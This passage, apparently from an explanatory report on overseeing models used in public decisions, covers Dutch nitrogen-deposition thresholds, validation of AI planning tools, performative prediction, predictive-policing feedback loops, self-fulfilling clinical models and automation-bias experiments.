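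A permit official cannot easily see any of this. A calculator printout from an official publication, *Berekening referentiesituatie en Beoogd* (2020), gives the highest calculated contribution for each protected site. The Raad van State describes the calculator's results as point estimates, meaning single best guesses.

### How the Dutch rules stand in 2026

The limit of 0.005 mol still applied in November 2026. In *Een ondergrens in de berekening van stikstofdepositiebijdragen voor vergunningverlening* (2024), Meijer and van Loon looked for a higher limit that science could justify. According to the Raad van State's summary, they found no basis in atmospheric science for any particular number. Petersen nevertheless argued for 1 mol, and the government now plans to round results to whole moles, which would reduce anything below 0.5 mol to zero.

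It is uncertain whether the courts will accept this. According to *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (Backes and Petersen, 2026), a judge could decide that the authority may ignore such small amounts if no model can reliably trace them to a source. But a judge could also decide that an unreliable calculation doesn't provide the certainty the law requires that a project will do no harm. The scientific support is disputed too. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (Boomsma, 2026), a parliamentary motion, refers to broad scientific agreement that results below 0.5 mol are too uncertain to use. A year earlier, the Raad van State had found no full consensus on Petersen's opinion.

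The government wants to introduce the new limit on 1 July 2027, six months earlier than planned, according to EenVandaag's *Stikstofwet gepresenteerd* (2026). Rijksoverheid's announcement, *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), makes this depend on final adoption of the new nitrogen targets and measures. The government must also put into law its rules for the zones around vulnerable nature and its controls on local increases. Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) reported on 20 November that the cabinet had set three hard conditions for the change. The government has also sent parliament a bill that would replace the present targets, which depend on how much nitrogen nature can bear, with emission targets for farming, industry and transport.

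A higher limit would remove much of the false precision but make the effects harder to check. Backes and Petersen point out that rounding amounts below the limit to zero leaves nothing to add up. People who start an activity below the limit also don't have to report it, so nobody can monitor the limit's effect separately. Backes and Petersen cite a study for the Dutch provinces that predicted very little extra nitrogen on average but possibly meaningful increases in some places.

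### Test cases an AI system has met before

AI developers usually test a tool on cases they kept out of its training data, which is sounder than testing a model on the data used to fit it. Batty and Torrens accept this method where data are plentiful and uniform, but warn that a model of the inner city may not apply to the suburbs. AI tools for planning can also fail in places unlike those in their data.

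Suppose a developer trains a tool on one council's past applications and keeps back 200 for the test. Of these, 180 are ordinary extensions, much like hundreds of others in the training data, and the tool gets 177 right. The other 20 involve listed buildings or flood plains, and it gets 10 right. The developer can truthfully report 93.5 per cent accuracy. In a historic river town where half the applications are like those 20, the same tool would get only about 74 per cent right.

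Language models are also hard to test because they learn from huge collections of text, which may include the published council decisions that a developer later uses as test cases. A correct answer could then come from recall. One remedy is to test the tool on decisions made after its training ended, preferably by a council whose applications the developer has never used.

### Simulated residents

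Some researchers now use language models to play the residents of a simulated town. They give each agent a description, such as a nurse with two children and no car, and ask the language model what that person would do if the council closed the bus route. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations of this general kind and found that many studies relied entirely on people's judgment of whether the agents were believable. They judged that even the most rigorous tests did not adequately show that a simulation was valid for its intended use.

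Believability is especially weak evidence here, because language models produce plausible text about almost anything. A match with known facts is not much stronger evidence. If the simulated town becomes segregated by income, the cause could be the agents' choices or the many descriptions of segregated towns in the training text. Whole paragraphs of written instructions also replace Batty and Torrens's seven rules, and changing a few words in the instructions might change the result.

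A fairer test would be to use the simulation to predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as how many people will give up the bus after a particular fare rise, and compare the prediction with a simple estimate from earlier fare rises. If the simulation passed, planners would have a reason to use it for bus fares, but they would need another test before using it to decide where to put housing.

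### Time saved and correct decisions

A council that tries out an AI assistant such as PlanAssist can easily measure how long officers take with it and without it. Saving time is a real benefit, but it is only a proxy for good decisions, like response time in New York. The time saved may even increase as decisions get worse, because an officer who stops opening the flood map will finish sooner, and the trial will count that as a success.

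To measure correct decisions, somebody has to establish the right answers independently. For example, experienced officers could decide the same cases without seeing the tool's output, or the organisers could plant known errors and count how many the officers catch. The trial also has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If a tool makes a serious mistake in one case in 100, a trial of 50 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none. An overseer who hears that a trial found no serious errors should ask how many cases it covered.

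### Questions for a validation report

A validation report is useful to an overseer if it answers questions like these.

- Which decision is the model for, and how large an error would change that decision?
- Which data did the builders use to fit the model, and which did they keep back until they had finished? If they saw the test results and then adjusted the model, they need new test data.
- How do the test cases differ from the cases in which officials will use the model? The answer should cover place, date and scale, since a good national total may hide bad estimates for single hectares.
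- How well does a simple rule do on the same test? A program that predicts next year's land use correctly for 97 per cent of plots sounds impressive. But if 98 per cent of plots never change use from one year to the next, a rule that always predicts "no change" does better.
- Which other models fit the data about as well, and would any of them lead to a different decision?
- Which assumptions has nobody tested, and how much does the result move when they change?
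- In which kinds of case does the model go wrong, how often, and in which direction?
- Who ran the test, can someone else repeat it, and which version did they use? AERIUS Calculator gets an update every year, and a test of last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's.

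## How can a model's use make its predictions look right?

Testing a model on new data works only if the model had no part in producing the data. Once officials act on a forecast, the model has helped produce the data, an effect called performativity. Some of the best-known work on performativity is about financial markets.

### MacKenzie's distinctions

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that some sentences perform an action as well as describe it. Saying "I apologize", for example, is itself an apology. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, applied this idea, called performativity, to economic models, and New England Diary summarises the three degrees of it in his work. He also names the opposite of the third degree. The planning examples below are invented.

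- Generic performativity: people use the model. A council consults a traffic model before a vote.
- Effective performativity: using the model makes a difference. The council builds a road that it would otherwise have rejected.
- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: using the model makes the world more like the model. Traffic rises to the predicted level because the council built the road.
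- Counterperformativity: using the model makes the world less like it, so the model becomes less accurate. A navigation app predicts that a back street will be empty and sends thousands of drivers down it.

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing share options, published in 1973. Traders in Chicago used prices calculated from it, and market prices moved closer to the formula's over the following years. They moved away again after the crash of 1987. MacKenzie thinks trading strategies based on the same theory may have made the crash worse.

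These claims are easy to confuse. In *The Scottish Verdict*, a review of MacKenzie's book, Healy (2009) quotes the scholars on its jacket. One writes that economists "help to make the world" they describe, while another writes only that finance theory and markets are "intertwined". Organizations and Markets' *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) objects that the scheme is ad hoc because supporters can call a model's failed predictions counterperformative. This objection is fair when nobody knows what would have happened without the model. The philosopher Uskali Mäki argues in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* that the comparison with Austin is wrong, since an apology works by convention and a model affects markets through ordinary cause and effect. If he is right, overseers benefit because researchers can measure causes and effects.

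### A road that fills up

Suppose a road is full at 60,000 vehicles a day, and widening it draws 8 more vehicles for every 10 it makes room for. A consultant forecasts 100,000 vehicles a day, so the council widens the road to carry that many. The extra room for 40,000 vehicles draws 32,000, bringing traffic to 92,000. An auditor finds that traffic is only 8 per cent below the forecast.

The consultant could have picked almost any higher number. If the council always builds to the forecast, then:

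traffic = 60,000 + 0.8 × (forecast − 60,000)

| Forecast, and capacity built | Traffic after opening | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 76,000 | 5 per cent |
| 100,000 | 92,000 | 8 per cent |
| 150,000 | 132,000 | 12 per cent |
| 200,000 | 172,000 | 14 per cent |

The shortfall stays below 20 per cent however high the forecast is. The National Academies reported an average error of 17 per cent in forecasts for real roads, so a consultant who picked 150,000 at random would appear more accurate than the average forecaster.

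If the council had not widened the road, traffic would have stayed at 60,000 vehicles. The argument for widening it was that traffic would reach 100,000 either way, and a traffic count on the wider road can't test that claim.

All this depends on drivers waiting to use the space. Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel had plenty of room and never filled up. So traffic far below the forecast is still strong evidence that the forecast was wrong, but traffic close to the forecast is only weak evidence that it was right if the road was full before the widening.

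### Evidence on induced demand

The figure of 0.8 is invented, but estimates from real cities are if anything higher. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared the length of road lanes in American cities with the distance people drove. On interstate highways, 10 per cent more road led to about 10 per cent more driving. On other roads the increase was probably slightly smaller. The extra driving came from residents who drove more, from commercial traffic and from people moving to the city. Adding one type of road drew little traffic away from the others.

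Elasticity is economists' term for the percentage increase in driving for each 1 per cent of extra road. In the invented example it starts at 0.8. If it were 1, traffic would fill whatever the council built, and every forecast above 60,000 would turn out exactly right.

Later estimates are also close to 1. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports nearly the same result for Japan and for the 545 largest European cities, which researchers in Barcelona studied using two decades of data.

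The main difficulty is separating cause from effect, because planners also build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Many early studies couldn't do this, and some researchers still consider the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Duranton and Turner tried to avoid the problem by using old maps, including a 1947 plan for the interstate network and a map of the railways in 1898. These old routes influenced where highways were built, and Duranton and Turner argued that they had no other effect on recent traffic.

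Induced demand is also easy to confuse with induced travel. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020) distinguishes the two, using induced travel as the broader measure, which covers all the extra driving that results from added capacity. A city-wide elasticity of 1 is an estimate of induced travel, and a council can't work out from it how many vehicles one particular widening will attract.

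Another objection is that extra trips can be worth having. If a wider road lets someone take a better job across town, the road has done some good even if it is as crowded as before. That is a reasonable argument for building some roads, but not for the ones a council approved because it expected them to relieve congestion.

### Models that retrain on their own effects

The consultant made only one forecast. Many newer systems retrain regularly, so each version learns from data that the previous version helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of this process.

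Write Z for a single case, such as one shop. Z consists of X, the facts the model uses, and Y, the outcome it predicts. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for how wrong the model is about that case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

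PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

E means the average. Since θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes its predictions and the world it is predicting.

A model can be "best" in two senses. A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives back the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

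An invented planning case shows the difference, using the same mathematics as their biased-coin example. Half of a city's shops are on weak streets and half are on strong ones. Without a model, 70 per cent of shops on weak streets and 30 per cent of shops on strong streets close within five years. The city then publishes predicted closure rates, and banks lend less where the prediction is high. The real closure rate rises by one point for every four points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by one point for every four points it is below.

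The first model learns from past data and predicts that 70 per cent of shops on weak streets will close. That is 20 points above 50, so the real rate rises by five points, to 75. The city retrains the model, which now predicts 75, and the real rate becomes 76.25. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the real rate settle at 76.7 per cent. The prediction is now exactly right, but nearly seven more shops in every 100 have closed on weak streets, and nearly seven fewer on strong streets, than would have closed without the model.

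The optimal model predicts a 90 per cent chance of closure for shops on weak streets, and 80 per cent of them close. Its percentages are wrong, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179). Its predictions push the closure rates on the two kinds of street further apart, which makes it easier to guess whether a given shop will close. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether the model is good for shopkeepers.

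### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ ÷ β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution of cases can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure the shift by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
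- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the data pull the parameters firmly towards one best value.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If ε is 0.3, β is 2 and γ is 1, the multiplier is at most 0.6. A distance of 100 then shrinks to at most 60 after one round, at most 36 after two, and below 1 after ten.

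Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, as might happen with a navigation app that every driver obeys. The app predicts a jam, so everybody avoids the road and it stays empty. The next day the app, retrained on that result, predicts an empty road, so everybody takes it and there is a jam.

Convergence does not guarantee an optimal model, although under some further conditions the stable model is close to the optimal one. The proof also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, and a recession could make that false. A low loss means that prediction errors are small, but it doesn't measure what happens to the people concerned.

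*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) points out that the framework includes no case in which nobody uses the model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing the model. This is the framework's biggest gap for a planning committee. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the truth, and questions whether such predictions are valuable.

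### Predictive policing

Researchers have closely studied this kind of feedback in software used to decide where police patrol. The best-known program is PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes it as once the most widely used in the United States. PredPol divides a city into boxes about 500 feet across and predicts crime in each from the type, place and time of past crimes. A recorded crime raises the prediction for its box, and the effect fades as the risk of aftershocks does after an earthquake.

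In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

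They then tested for feedback by assuming that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added those crimes to the data each day, and the predictions for the targeted boxes increasingly exceeded those for the rest.

The first result shows an algorithm reproducing a bias in police records. The second shows a loop, but only if patrols do find more crime. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's own predictions. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company answered that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study looked at drug crimes because health surveys offered an independent measure of drug use, and that all police records depend on where police look and who reports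 crimes. This reply defends the general argument well, but it does not establish how strong the loop is for burglary.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and the balls of that colour represent its recorded crimes. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

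If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, an observer can't learn this from the urn, because the long-run share of visits is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. If the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other, the second eventually gets all the visits. An auditor would then find that almost all newly recorded crime was where the model had predicted it.

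The result is much less extreme when residents also report crimes, because those reports come in regardless of where the officer goes. In the same example, the second neighbourhood should get 52.4 per cent of visits, and the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives it about 53.6 per cent if reports and discoveries carry equal weight. But this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate, which they often don't. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

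They also propose a correction that discards a larger share of the discoveries from places where police go more often. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and an officer spends 90 per cent of days in the first and 10 per cent in the second. The department discards 90 per cent of discoveries from the first area and 10 per cent from the second. Each area then contributes 9 per cent of its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second). In their simulations, this correction brought the estimates close to the true crime rates.

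### Field evidence on policing

The main field evidence against the critics is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes without knowing whether an algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) found no significant difference between the algorithm's boxes and the analysts' in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

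Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, although they state the trial's limits clearly. The trial counted arrests but not stops and searches, and it couldn't show whether arrests were biased to begin with. It also wasn't designed to detect a slow feedback loop. Days using the analyst's maps and days using the algorithm's were mixed at random, so if patrols gradually distorted the crime records, both sets of maps could have been affected.

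*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction where the set of crimes PredPol counted changed in November 2019. The program kept calculating boxes the old way but didn't show them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, and racial disparities grew in arrests for traffic incidents and for serious violent crime.

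Whether the loop raises or lowers predictions therefore depends on the type of crime. Patrols seem to deter burglars, which lowers the recorded crime in a box and then the prediction for it. Traffic offences mostly come to light when an officer is there to see them, so a program trained on them could easily reinforce its own predictions. None of these studies documents a runaway loop in a working system.

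Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They found that hot-spot policing, an older method that sends police to places with many past crimes, also creates feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

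### Household projections

Planners can create the same circularity when they use household projections to decide how many homes to build. A projection multiplies the expected number of people in each age group by the share who head a household. That share depends partly on whether people can find somewhere to live.

Suppose a town always has 10,000 people aged 25 to 34, and 45 per cent of them headed a household in 2001. Homes then became scarce, more young adults stayed with their parents, and by 2011 the share had fallen to 40 per cent. A statistician who extends the trend gets 35 per cent for 2021, or 3,500 households. The council plans homes for 3,500 households in this age group, and the next census finds about 3,500. The projection looks accurate, but at the 2001 rate there would have been 1,000 more households. Longer education or later marriage could also explain part of the fall,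 so the council can't just plan for the 2001 rate instead.

Population projections can have the same problem. People move to districts that build homes, and projections then extend that growth into the future. A district that refused most housing applications has little growth to project, so it appears to need fewer homes.

In 2018, the Office for National Statistics published household projections for England that took household trends from only the 2001 and 2011 censuses. Earlier projections had used data going back to 1971. Projected growth fell from about 210,000 households a year to 159,000, partly because the population projections were also lower. Critics said the shorter period built the housing shortage into the figures, and the government told councils to keep using the earlier projections. In December 2024 it replaced household projections with a formula that starts from 0.8 per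 cent of an area's existing homes and adds more where homes are expensive compared with earnings. A place that built little in the past still starts from a lower number, but high prices relative to earnings raise it.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

A model's accuracy after deployment can hide the harm it does to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

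Suppose the hospital had 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and used to treat them all. Sixty of those with slow-growing tumours survived, and would have survived without treatment. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours survived, but only 20 in 100 such patients survive once the hospital stops treating them.

A standard measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more deaths have widened the gap between the two groups.

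A model whose use does good can instead look less accurate. Suppose a fire department that used to inspect no buildings starts inspecting the 100 that a model scores as high-risk, but not another 100 that it scores lower. Fires in the high-risk group fall from ten to four, while the other group has two fires both before and after. The AUC falls because the inspections prevented many of the fires the model had predicted.

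| | Radiotherapy model | Fire-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before and after | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.68, then 0.59 |
| Harm before and after | 100 deaths, then 120 | 12 fires, then 6 |
| Decision of an overseer who watches only the AUC | Keep the model | Scrap the model |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rising AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on what officials did before and whom they treat now. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with two groups and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, but their simulations produced harmful models of this kind without extreme assumptions.

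An overseer can also compare the predicted percentages with what happened. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did, so an overseer could see that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's percentages are right both before and after its introduction, using it has not changed anyone's outcome. A mismatch can mean harm, benefit or an unrelated change. To tell which, an overseer needs to know what happens without the model, ideally from a randomised trial.

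The warning also disappears if the hospital retrains the model. The new version would predict 20 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, and 20 per cent of those patients would survive. An overseer who saw only the new data would find the percentages exactly right and could not tell that twice as many of these patients used to survive.

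## When do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

If later data can't reveal that a model is wrong, much depends on whether the person reading its output notices the error. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s, at first with pilots in mind. They gave people a computer aid that was usually right, made it fail at chosen moments and counted how many people went along with the error.

### The flight task

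The classic experiment is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), with details in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students each flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

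The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have avoided every error.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
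| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. On these figures, the aid's advantage would disappear if it were wrong on about 20 per cent of events instead of 12, assuming people relied on it just as much. A checking tool could therefore reduce a council's total number of mistakes while causing some that an unaided officer would almost never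 make.

The students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they believed it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map obeyed more of its wrong instructions, and those who thought it gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer. But they answered these questions after the task, which may have shaped their answers.

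### Attention and a good record

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such errors mainly by attention. People with several tasks have to ration their attention, and an automated task that usually goes well seems to need little of it. They attend instead to the tasks they do by hand, like steering with the joystick. When the machine fails, they are looking elsewhere, or they look at the right gauge without thinking hard enough to see that it contradicts the machine. The habit gets stronger because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

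A review of earlier experiments found that people monitored automated systems too little when they had several tasks at once, a problem called complacency. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone didn't cure it.

This account explains why a better machine can get less scrutiny. Suppose a tool reports whether a site floods, and an officer can check each answer against the flood map in five minutes. If the tool is wrong in one case in ten, an officer who checks every case finds an error about every 50 minutes. If it is wrong in one case in 100, each error takes more than eight hours to find. Checking less is partly a sensible response to a good tool. It becomes automation bias only when the officer checks less than the stakes justify.

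A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Adding a second person did not reduce errors when Skitka tested 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. The pairs obeyed as many of the aid's wrong instructions (commission errors) and missed as many unannounced events (omission errors). Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify everything. Only explaining the two kinds of error helped. Students who heard the explanation obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events just as often. The pairs may not have been a fair test of a second opinion,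 because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, though a senior planner who countersigns reports between meetings may be just as distracted.

### The effort of correcting a mistake

Following the aid in the flight task took about as much effort as ignoring it, but in an office, rejecting advice usually takes longer than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States to test whether the extra effort matters. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while others also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as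 wrong.

Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for differences between participants. The extra effort therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept figures in general, without making them less accurate.

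That balance depends on how often the tool is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones. If a tool were right 95 per cent of the time, making people more willing to accept its answers would probably raise their measured accuracy, because they would change fewer right answers to wrong ones. But they would also miss more of the tool's errors, and in planning those errors may matter most.

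The type of error mattered more than the extra work. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when finding them meant applying the rules in the instructions. One table had a figure that was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Similarly, a planning officer would probably notice a misspelt street name in a machine's summary sooner than a misapplied policy on flood risk.

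Participants who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways that explain the result. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

Experts who correct a machine's wrong suggestions can still miss what it leaves out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied experts labelling passages of medical text, some of whom were given automatic suggestions. When the program picked the right passage but the wrong label, the typical expert accepted the suggestion unchanged only 17 per cent of the time. But where the program suggested nothing, experts who were used to getting suggestions labelled 58 per cent of the important passages,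 compared with 74 per cent for those working without suggestions. The experts with suggestions showed less initiative but reported the opposite in the exit survey, so asking officers whether a tool has made them less thorough may not reveal much.

### Machines compared with human advisers

People also follow wrong advice from other people, so an officer who accepts a bad forecast from a computer might have accepted the same forecast from a consultant. To test whether the source matters, researchers give everyone the same advice and change only who they say wrote it.

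Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's, and published three experiments in 2023. The first two used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which conflicted with other evidence they had. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In all three experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

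In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, it did matter whether a score was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed the teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. They told the teachers at random that an AI or another person had given the score, and let them revise it. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand if they thought it came from an AI. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, points out that this conflicts with the teachers' stated distrust of AI. The students in the flight task expressed a similar distrust.

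The results may differ because the Dutch participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas the Greek teachers had to mark the work themselves to discover that the score was wrong. If so, people favour the machine mostly when checking it means doing the job again. Neither experiment tested this directly.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also found that lay people preferred advice from machines. In six experiments, participants made numerical estimates and forecasts, and they moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professionals who forecast regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

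### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether people whose training covers machine advice are better at resisting wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

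When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, and members of the public 18.2 per cent. Training may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the groups. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by following even wrong advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

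The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate. But a council that reads "extensively tested" in a supplier's brochure could end up trusting a tool that nobody has tested on the kind of application it handles.

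Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials. But that figure includes every trial in which somebody kept their answer after correct advice from the AI, and many of those people must have had the right answer already.

### Following the advice that fits

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong with human advice as with the algorithm's.

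In an invented example, a planning office's risk tool wrongly flags ten applications for hostels and ten for family houses. Officers who expect trouble from hostels overrule two of the hostel flags but six of the house flags. The tool made the same number of mistakes about each group, but eight hostel applicants and only four house-builders suffer from them. An auditor who tests only the tool will find nothing unfair, and the officers can point to their eight overrides as proof that they use their own judgment.

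The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but was offered after the fact. Civil servants might always have behaved differently from the public in this task, or the earlier result might not be robust. The evidence that officials follow machines selectively on ethnic lines is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone suggests.

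### Rejecting advice that is right

Overruling a machine can do as much damage as obeying it. In 2015 experiments summarised by Beck and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were reluctant to rely on it, a reaction called algorithm aversion. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistakes more easily.

Concern about appearances can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85 per cent accurate. A group with reason to care how others saw them followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 per cent of the time, so each rejection lowered their chance of being right by about 60 percentage points. Together, these figures account for the group's overall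 accuracy being 2.7 points lower. A councillor who wants to look independent in a public meeting might overrule a sound forecast for the same reason.

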